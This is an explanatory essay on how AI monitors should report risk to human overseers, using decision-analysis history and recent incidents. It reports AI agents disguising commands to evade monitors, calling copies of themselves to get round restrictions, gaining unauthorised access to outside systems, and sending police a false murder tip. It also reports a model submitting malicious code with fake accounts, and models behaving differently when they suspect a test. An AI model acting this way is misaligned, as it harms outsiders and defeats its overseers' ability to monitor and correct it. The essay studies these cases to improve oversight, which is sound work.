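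Stating probabilities helps least when people have too many alarms to read. If an overseer receives 200 alerts a day and needs three minutes for each, reading them all takes ten hours, however well calibrated they are. AI monitors can easily produce that many. The probabilities can still help the overseer decide which alerts to read first. But if two alerts are equally probable, a threat to the payroll should come before a threat to old documents, and the monitor can rank them correctly only if someone has given it information about what each agent could damage.

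## Do people decide better when told the odds or when told what to do?

Sending overseers a probability and leaving the decision to them works only if they can use the probability to decide. If they can't, they may do worse than someone who gets good advice. Two researchers became less confident in the method after giving an Israeli minister the odds in 1975.

### The 1975 experiment in Israel

In early 1975, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was trying to broker an agreement between Israel and Egypt. The CIA thought that failure would have dire consequences for the region. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, doubted this and wanted his own analysis. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes the analysis he received from Zvi Lanir, who ran a new research centre in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist at the Hebrew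 University.

Lanir and Kahneman listed 22 events that might seriously worry Israel's leaders, such as all-out war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan. Nineteen people (ministry analysts, other ministry staff and academics) estimated how likely each event was by the end of the year if the talks succeeded and if they failed. When the reason for failure mattered, they gave separate estimates for four kinds of failure. The interviews took three hours on average, but the report was under 2,000 words long. Lanir and Kahneman compared the report to the dials in a cockpit, where a pilot quickly notices a reading that looks wrong.

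The experts agreed that the main harm from failure would be a higher chance of war. When the ministry's director-general saw the figure for war with Syria, he said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." More than 2,300 Israeli soldiers had died in the 1973 war. If another war killed as many, raising the chance of war by ten percentage points would mean about 230 more deaths on average. Avoiding that risk might still not have been worth a large concession to Egypt, but he would have had to compare the two to know. Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting" and said the report had helped him because a few of its judgments surprised him and made him think harder.

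Lanir and Kahneman drew different lessons from this. Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis because the readers cared so little about the numbers, though he still preferred the short format to the usual intelligence essay. Lanir was more troubled by how hard the experts had found it to judge how likely one event would be if another happened first, but he was encouraged that the questions had made them rethink their views.

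When the two men reread the report decades later, they found a deeper flaw. The experts had said that failed talks would raise the chance of war but not the chance that the Jordanian or Saudi regime would fall, although a war would obviously have put both regimes at risk. They seem to have answered the easier question of whether failed talks would directly cause each event. Lanir and Kahneman call these judgments "profoundly flawed". The numerical error may have been modest, since a ten-point rise in the chance of war can raise the chance of a coup by at most ten points, even if war makes a coup certain. But the probabilities were also implausibly close to 50 per cent. The director-general therefore had good reason to distrust the figures, although he gave a different reason for doing so.

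### The 1976 trial of percentages

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried numerical probabilities on a larger group of readers in January 1976, when its analysts began putting percentages in some reports, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the idea to senior defence officials who were tired of phrases such as "hostilities possibly will", and to two DIA directors who thought analysts could be as precise as weather forecasters.

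The agency asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but few liked the letters, so in July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgment in its short current reports. The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer.

The replies are weak evidence that the numbers helped, because five readers in six didn't respond and those who did may have been the ones who cared about the subject. They said the percentages gave them more confidence in the agency's judgments, which is good only if that confidence was warranted. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the reports, told Marchio that nobody had consistently tracked whether it was. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 readers and producers of intelligence found little interest in numerical scales, although some Pentagon officials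 praised the agency's numbers the following year.

The trial seems to have ended mainly because its sponsors left. The deputy secretary of defense who had pushed for it left in January 1977, and the agency's director left seven months later. The next director had already doubted that explicit statements of uncertainty would be useful.

### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011, American officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published accounts of the estimates President Obama heard. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance at 95 per cent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60, and most others said about 80. A "red team", whose job was to question the evidence, said 30 or 40, depending on the account. Obama complained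 that the estimates gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on 50/50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president could have combined the estimates logically. Suppose one urn holds 40 red marbles out of 100 and another holds 80. Someone who draws a marble without knowing which urn it comes from has a 60 per cent chance of getting a red one, and any lower figure would give the first urn extra weight for no reason. Similarly, someone who finds several estimates equally credible should average them. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69 per cent. The 40 deserves less weight because it came from a red team that was told to be sceptical, and leaving it out raises the average to 78. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to weigh the estimates and give the president one number, since they know far more than he does about how each colleague reached an estimate.

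Averaging works only if the analysts have seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start with a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country has secretly imported weapons and moves to 30 per cent. The other learns that its air force has held unannounced exercises and moves to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either analyst, about 84 per cent if the facts are independent evidence.

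Unless the individual estimates appear below it, a single number can also hide disagreement, as Israel's official estimate did in 1973. A better number probably wouldn't have changed Obama's decision. He ordered the raid believing the odds were even, so his threshold was presumably no higher than 50 per cent.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's second proposal is more useful. They want analysts to express confidence as "responsiveness", meaning how much an estimate might change in a given time as new information comes in. They give three versions of an estimate that there is a 70 per cent chance bin Laden is in the compound. To see why responsiveness matters, suppose that a pointless raid and a missed chance to catch him would each count as a loss of 100. Raiding immediately then has an average loss of 30. The table shows the average loss from waiting a month and then choosing, if bin Laden stays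 where he is.

| Where the estimate could be in a month | Average loss after waiting |
|---|---|
| 60, 70 or 80 per cent, all equally likely | 30 |
| 80 per cent (a 75 per cent chance), 50 (20 per cent) or 0 (5 per cent) | 25 |
| 100 per cent (a 35 per cent chance), 70 (50 per cent) or 0 (15 per cent) | 15 |

In the first case, waiting is pointless because the president would order the raid whatever he learned. In the third, waiting halves the average loss, so it might be worth the risk that bin Laden notices the surveillance and leaves. An analyst could honestly report "low confidence" in all three cases, so that report wouldn't help the president decide whether to wait.

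The possible future estimates in each row average 70 per cent. They have to, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now. Analysts can use this to check their own work.

### Experiments with security officials

Critics of numerical estimates fear that officials will mistake a guess for a measurement and rush into action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) on 407 people at two American military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel. Participants read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue, and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Some saw the chances described in words such as "likely", and others saw percentages. The researchers also tested members of the public online.

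| Group | Change in support when the chances were in numbers |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three kinds of operation | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 199 officials, hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public, three kinds of operation | −0.45 |

If the numbers had any effect, they made people more cautious. In the second group of officials, they also raised willingness to wait for more information from 3.14 to 4.11 on the same scale.

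The researchers don't know why. One possible reason is that numbers are easier to combine. In the rescue scenario, the second group read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive, which sounds promising. The other participants read 65 and 80 per cent, which multiply to only a 52 per cent chance of success. But more caution isn't always better, and the researchers say that people may simply dislike basing decisions on numbers.

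In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked 208 of the officials to estimate probabilities themselves. Those who used percentages had average error scores 14 per cent worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave too many answers near 0 or 100. Other ways of scoring the phrases reduced the gap to between 6 and 11 per cent. Most of the gap came from the weakest estimators, and the better half did not differ significantly between the two formats. Numbers may therefore help people who read estimates but make some of the people who write them less accurate. The researchers think training could correct this problem, since an hour of training has made other forecasters less overconfident.

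### Showing the problem or choosing the response

None of these officials received advice, so their decisions can't be used to compare advice with odds. Aviation researchers have made a similar comparison between status displays, which show a pilot what is wrong, and command displays, which tell the pilot what to do.

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but they require nearly opposite responses from the pilot. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports an experiment in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that showed how to respond. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

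Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. In one comparison, pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. At those rates, an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would increase stalls, and it would have to be right more than about 83 per cent of the time to reduce them.

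Experiments on military decisions had similar results. In 1990, Charles Crocoll and Bruce Coury had volunteers identify approaching aircraft and decide whether to fire on them. Some saw the computer's identification, some saw its recommended action and some saw both. When the computer was wrong, performance dropped least among those who saw only the identification. In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman gave people a few seconds to choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Computer recommendations sped up their choices, but wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did.

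A person who sees "ice on the tail" still has to think about what to do, and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should, whereas someone who sees "retract the flaps" can obey without thinking about ice. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a broader version of this finding, the lumberjack effect, which rests on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. The harm appeared mostly when machines went from analysing information to selecting actions. The paper was a reply to Jamieson and Skraaning, who had questioned in 2019 whether the effect applies to complex work outside the laboratory. Slides hosted by NASA suggest that people would cope better with failures if they could see how the machine works,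 which might preserve the benefits of automation.

These experiments support telling an overseer what the monitor has found rather than what to do about it, but they don't show that a probability is the best way to report the finding. The icing display gave a location without a probability. A monitor that displayed "this agent is hostile" would also be giving a status without a probability, and it could mislead an overseer nearly as badly as one that displayed "suspend this agent".

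### How advice changes the cost of being wrong

Advice can distort a decision even when the person doubts the advice. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the judge will be in more trouble if a computer had recommended against release than if there had been no recommendation. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this effect mathematically by making a mistake worse for the decision maker if it goes against the advice. The extra loss, D, could come from an audit, public criticism or regret.

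With F as the loss from acting needlessly and M as the extra loss from a miss, the usual threshold for acting is F/(F + M). Advice to act adds D to the loss from a miss, so the threshold falls to

F / (F + M + D)

Advice not to act adds D to the loss from a false alarm, so the threshold rises to

(F + D) / (F + M + D)

For the payroll overseer, F is 40 and M is 60, which gives the usual threshold of 40 per cent. Suppose D is also 60. The overseer will then suspend an agent at a 25 per cent chance of hostility if the monitor recommends suspension, but only at 62.5 per cent if it recommends leaving the agent running. At a 30 per cent chance, an overseer advised to suspend will accept a loss of 40 to avoid an average loss of 30. This leaves the company worse off, even though the overseer has understood the evidence perfectly.

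The advice also makes people fail to use what they know. An overseer may have heard that a manager told the agent to delete the files whose deletion looked suspicious. This should lower the overseer's own estimate, but the estimate may still be above the 25 per cent threshold, which would leave the decision unchanged.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm should give a recommendation less often if people are afraid to overrule it, and return "don't know" when the case is close. They extend this to probabilities given without a recommendation. A doctor who sees a high risk score may feel that the computer has recommended a test, even if it only gave a number. In their model, withholding scores that add little to what the person already knows can therefore help.

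This weakens the claim that a probability leaves the decision entirely to the reader. But withholding the probability would also withhold evidence, and a company could try to reduce D instead. Suppose it records that the payroll overseer should stop an agent when the probability that it is hostile reaches 40 per cent. An overseer who leaves an agent running at 30 per cent has then followed the agreed rule, and is easier to defend if the agent proves hostile.

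The model doesn't determine how large D is in practice. In research that McLaughlin and Spiess cite, Alex Albright found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks when setting bail. In a laboratory experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that risk scores could make people too sensitive to risk and less attentive to other things that mattered. So a score can change people's priorities as well as their beliefs, even when it comes without advice.

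Recent trials of AI advice have had mixed results at best. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computer's risk assessment and recommendation in only some cases. The recommendations didn't make the bail decisions significantly more accurate. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors access to a chatbot's advice on six cases. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others, although all 44 had been trained to use AI and could ignore the advice.

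### When advice works better

Whether people decide better with advice or with odds depends heavily on how often the advice is right. Suppose people given advice instead of odds are 10 percentage points more likely to choose well when the machine is right and 40 points less likely when it is wrong. Advice is then better overall if the machine is right more than 80 per cent of the time. The break-even point would be higher if the machine's mistakes were concentrated in the most serious cases.

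Time pressure also favours advice. The icing researchers thought command displays might be preferable when a pilot has to respond to a stall at once, even if the displays are sometimes wrong. They preferred status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would be disastrous. These conditions can conflict, since a stall is urgent and the wrong response to it can be fatal. The choice then depends on how much worse pilots do when they work out the response themselves.

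Good advice also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for the person receiving it. A recommended response to tail icing suits nearly every pilot, because they all want to keep the plane in the air. Overseers differ much more in how they weigh mistakes, so a monitor should recommend an action only if it has that overseer's F and M, or a threshold the overseer has chosen.

Advice that takes those consequences into account could help a reader like the Israeli director-general, who had the probability but apparently didn't weigh it against anything. The advice can also come with the odds. In the experiment on salting roads, people made better decisions when they had the chance of freezing as well as the computer's recommendation. An overseer who sees "suspend: 12 per cent, against your threshold of 5" can act immediately or, if there is time, notice that the threshold is out of date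 because today is payday.

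## What do AI monitors report today, and who sets the threshold?

An overseer who suspends agents above a 5 per cent chance of hostility needs an estimate of that chance as a percentage. The monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described mainly uses severity levels, flags and rules for passing a case to a human. Someone at the company chose the threshold for each of these, but the descriptions don't express it as a probability.

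### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI's staff use AI agents to write and run code. In March 2026 the company described a monitor that checks those agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that the people in charge of them didn't intend. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It covers about 99.9 per cent of the company's internal coding traffic and reads everything the agent saw and did in a session, including its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI also checks the same sessions with other monitors, including older models, which gives some protection if a model covers up for a copy of itself.

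The monitor sorts what it finds by type of behaviour and severity, and the more severe cases go to a human within 30 minutes. Some agents had disguised commands to get them past monitors, some had called other copies of themselves to get round a restriction, and others had tried to upload files to the public internet. Over tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level.

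If there were 20 million sessions, about one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. That rate indicates the reviewers' workload, but not how likely a flagged agent was to be hostile. Like "high risk", "moderate" could describe either a probable minor breach or an improbable disaster.

Reviewers could attach a probability to the "moderate" label by recording how many moderate alerts they confirm. If they confirmed 700 of 1,000, the next moderate alert would have about a 70 per cent chance of being genuine, as long as the agents and the monitor had not changed.

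The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised the worst behaviour. Suppose it would catch one sabotage attempt in ten. There could then have been 30 attempts in the 20 million sessions, and it would still have had about a 4 per cent chance of missing them all. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, and more besides. That is a weak test, because employees report only what they notice. (How far anyone can trust a monitor's scores is a question for the next section.)

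A severity rating can also depend on a guess about the agent's motive. In one session, an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent began to reply with instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to take control of whatever was asking. Other readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. Both interpretations came from the same transcript, so a severity rating based on motive would have depended on which one the grader preferred.

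OpenAI trained the monitor, defined the levels, decided which cases a human should see and employs the reviewers. This is sensible to the extent that the company bears the consequences, since it loses the work when someone stops a harmless agent and suffers much of the damage when nobody stops a hostile one. But an agent that leaks files or attacks other systems also harms outsiders. Suppose the company loses 1 unit from a needless stop and an extra 9 from a miss, while outsiders lose 90 from a miss. The company's own threshold would be 10 per cent, while one that counted everyone's losses would be 1 per cent. An honest company could therefore leave many agents running that outsiders would want it to stop.

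### Anthropic's monitors

A review within 30 minutes can limit the damage from an attack, but an agent can delete files or send them elsewhere in seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

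Here the machine acts first and a human reviews the action afterwards, which makes sense when a false alarm costs little. If restarting a test costs £5 and an escape would cost £10,000, the action threshold is a 0.05 per cent probability of escape. At that threshold, the same classifier would be a nuisance if it monitored employees' ordinary work, where each needless block might waste an afternoon.

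Anthropic has also searched old records for misconduct, as its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the scan had missed.

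The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The first stage had a very low reporting threshold: only one in 2.3 million of the transcripts it passed on contained one of the four incidents. No human team could have worked with that ratio, but an AI reviewer can. Anthropic set the more consequential threshold at the end, when it decided which cases were of "similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four more kinds of unintended action by Claude models, which the company judged significantly less severe, with minimal real-world impact. People affected by an action may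 judge its severity differently, as the police in Philadelphia did in one of those cases.

The same company often both estimates a risk and decides whether to accept it. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Deciding whether a risk is "significant" requires estimating its probability and judging how much probability is acceptable, and Anthropic did both. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the American think tank IST, notes that Anthropic has since added a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before it lets agents use the model more widely inside the company. The review creates a clear point for deciding whether to proceed, but Anthropic still makes that decision itself.

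Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. Assessors can find out by testing whether a monitor misses things or gives unreliable alerts, but not how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one leak.

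### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI also monitors users of its chatbot, ChatGPT. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, about a dozen employees discussed her chats. Some thought the chats pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police.

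The managers decided not to tell the police. OpenAI's rule was to report only a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and they judged that this case didn't meet it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI didn't detect.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed an education assistant, five students aged 12 and 13, and herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. It found her second account only after the police released her name.

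Canadian ministers summoned the company's executives two weeks later. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the minister for AI on 26 February that the company had already changed its criteria for referring users to the police. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new criteria.

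O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have found the account in time by applying the new criteria to the users it had already banned. The letter mentions no such check. If a company stores an estimate with each case, it can search for every case between the old threshold and the new one. Otherwise, it has to reread the files it marked "not referred".

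Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### A wrong estimate or a wrong threshold?

The employees and managers could have disagreed about how dangerous the user was, or about how dangerous a user must be before the company calls the police. Either disagreement would have led to the same argument, as these invented figures show.

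| | Employees' estimate | Employees' threshold | Managers' estimate | Managers' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about the danger | 6 per cent | 3 per cent | 1 per cent | 3 per cent |
| They disagree about when to call | 2 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 5 per cent |

In both rows, the employees want to call the police and the managers don't. In the first row, more evidence or a second opinion on the conversations might resolve the disagreement. In the second, they agree about the evidence and need to discuss how harmful a needless police visit would be compared with a missed attack.

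The public accounts leave unclear whether the employees and managers disagreed about the level of danger or about the threshold for a warning. The Next Web reports that the employees saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm, which suggests that they rated the danger higher than the managers did. But it also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company applied a "higher threshold". OpenAI hasn't released the conversations, so outsiders can't make their own estimate of the danger.

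The attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the account, so the managers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. In that case the fault was in the rule, which required an imminent threat. Waiting for a threat to become imminent is reasonable if more evidence will arrive in the meantime. But OpenAI cut off its main source of evidence by banning the account, and it didn't notice the user's replacement account. It should have asked how likely the user was ever to carry out an attack, since June was probably its last chance to warn anyone.

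News coverage has described the new criteria as a lower threshold, but they also change the estimate. Someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot where or when it will happen, so the absence of a target, means and timing doesn't show that a user is harmless. Dropping the requirement for these details corrects a mistake about evidence, which OpenAI could have done without changing its threshold.

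The shooting alone can't show which was wrong. It is some evidence that a low estimate was too low, since an attack is ten times as likely if the true chance was 10 per cent as if it was 1 per cent. But people are examining this account because its user went on to kill. Suppose OpenAI had correctly estimated that each of 500 users had a 0.2 per cent chance of committing a serious attack, and had referred none of them. The chance of at least one attack would still have been 63 per cent. If one happened, the attacker's file would look like a terrible misjudgment even though the estimate in it was right.

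The threshold could still be wrong. At 0.2 per cent, a call to the police is justified if an attack would be more than 500 times as bad as a needless referral, assuming the call would prevent the attack. Many people would say the murder of eight people easily meets that test. If a call would prevent only one attack in five, the attack must be more than 2,500 times as bad. Nobody knows what the RCMP would have done with a referral in this case, or whether the law would have let them intervene.

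To test the estimates, someone would need all the unreferred cases, a probability for each, and a way to find out what the users did next. OpenAI can't easily find that out by itself, because it may never learn of an attack that makes only the local news. Other people could challenge the threshold without this follow-up if the company published how many needless referrals it considers as bad as one missed attack.

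### Referrals, lawsuits and privacy

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current procedure. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context. More serious cases go to a deeper investigation that rates the overall risk by structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so it still uses the old phrase but defines it more loosely.

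OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. The total could have risen because OpenAI lowered its threshold, because its systems found more evidence, or because more users talked about violence. The number also doesn't show whether most referrals concerned real threats. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

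In support, OpenAI cited news coverage of a farmer in Brazil. The police accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

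The referral may have saved a child, or it may have put an innocent man in custody for nearly eight weeks. The lawyer's complaint matters in either case, because a message can read very differently beside the reply that prompted it. An agency that receives half a conversation can't properly check the company's estimate and is likely to adopt it.

The privacy objection covers more than detention. As OpenAI acknowledges in its policy, people write about violence because they are afraid, angry or writing fiction. If they think a company may pass their words to the police, some will stop confiding in a chatbot, including some whom it might have steered towards help. This loss falls mostly on people whom OpenAI would never refer, so reviewing the referrals won't reveal it. O'Leary gives users' privacy as a reason for caution, and it is a good reason to set a higher threshold, but not to lower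 the estimate of how dangerous any particular user is.

Legal pressure, however, favors notifying the police. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco for failing to do so, joining dozens of claims on behalf of victims and their families. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused. The province also says that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss many of the earlier lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

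These lawsuits all concern a failure to refer a dangerous user to the police. A user whom OpenAI refers needlessly is less likely to sue, because they may never learn where the police got their information. This gives the company an incentive to refer too many people, just as intelligence agencies that have missed one threat tend to raise false alarms about the next.

OpenAI sets the threshold, although needless referrals mostly harm users and missed attacks mostly harm the public. When Altman apologised, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats, and OpenAI could reverse its new policy at any time. A legislature could set the threshold instead, since it answers to both groups. But a company could get around a legal threshold by adjusting its estimates. If the law required a referral at 2 per cent, a company that wanted to avoid referrals could rate a borderline user at 1.9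 per cent, while one that feared lawsuits could rate the same user at 2.1 per cent. The law would therefore also have to require outside checks on the estimates.

### A tip that no human approved

OpenAI's referrals at least pass through human reviewers. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to the police in Philadelphia without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips.

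Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. The model wrote that it might have information and said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description of a suspect.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police department learned of it only when Anthropic contacted it in October, 81 days later, and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

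The case shows how an AI system can issue a warning with no probability estimate behind it, although Claude wasn't acting as a monitor and doesn't seem to have been assessing whether anyone was guilty. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit filling in forms. They therefore left the model to decide whether a false murder tip counted as destructive.

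The spam filter was the only safeguard that worked. Police can't rely on filters if AI agents begin to send tips in large numbers, because a filter strict enough to stop them all would probably discard some genuine tips from the public. A simpler precaution is to prevent an agent from contacting the police unless a named person approves the message. Approval would take time, but few murder tips are too urgent to wait for someone to read them.

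### Conduct and intent in a British test

Ten days after the Philadelphia tip, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents being tested had taken sustained action against real people and organisations.

One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet on and the model's cyber safeguards off, its normal practice for such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer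 refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a total of 19 attempted actions against outsiders across the models involved.

AISI discovered all this afterwards from network traffic. It then scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour and began building real-time monitoring, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

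The model's actions are not in doubt, but it is harder to establish whether it meant to harm a real person, because it may have believed that the maintainer was part of the test. In August, AISI couldn't say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it had thought the scenario was fictional.

An overseer who only has to decide whether to stop the agent doesn't need to know whether the model thought its targets were real, because the fake accounts and malicious code could do the same damage either way. Intent matters when the overseer then decides whether to trust the model with other work. A model that attacks only people it sincerely believes are fictional is mainly a danger in tests, while one that doesn't care whether they are real could be dangerous anywhere.

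In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this by recreating the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In some replays the researchers stated that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but AISI (2026) found that this didn't lower the rate of attacks.

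That result should change an estimate of intent. Suppose an analyst begins with a 60 per cent chance that the model attacked because it sincerely thought the maintainer was fictional. If so, telling it that the maintainer is real should usually reduce the attacks, and the analyst puts the chance of no reduction at only 20 per cent. If the model doesn't care who is real, that chance might be 90 per cent. Because the attacks didn't fall in the replays, the probability of a sincere mistake drops to 25 per cent. It isn't zero, because the model might not have believed the researchers.

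This is also a warning about monitors that read a model's reasoning. If an agent writes "this person is simulated" before it attacks, a monitor may accept the statement and lower its estimate of hostility. Järviniemi and colleagues think invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that nothing is real. A report on such a case can describe the conduct separately from the inference about intent.

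Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Whether these models act differently when they suspect a test could greatly change an estimate of how they behave at work. Suppose a model attacks in 2 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in nine out of ten evaluation runs, evaluators will see attacks in 3.8 per cent of them. If it suspects a test in only one out of ten comparable situations at work, it will attack in 18.2 per cent of them. Comparing the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't would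 help reveal such a difference, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

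## Can an AI monitor's probabilities be believed?

A monitor built on a language model can give a percentage for almost any question. In recent tests, the better models were very good at ranking cases by risk, but their percentages were often badly wrong.

### Four ways to get a probability

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | The model writes "12 per cent" | Rewording the question can change the answer |
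| Ask for a word | The model writes "unlikely" | The reader may attach a different probability to the word |
| Read the probability of the next token | "Yes" has a 12 per cent chance of being the next word | Developers need access to the model's internal calculations |
| Ask repeatedly | "Yes" in 6 runs out of 10 counts as 60 per cent | Every run may repeat the same mistake |

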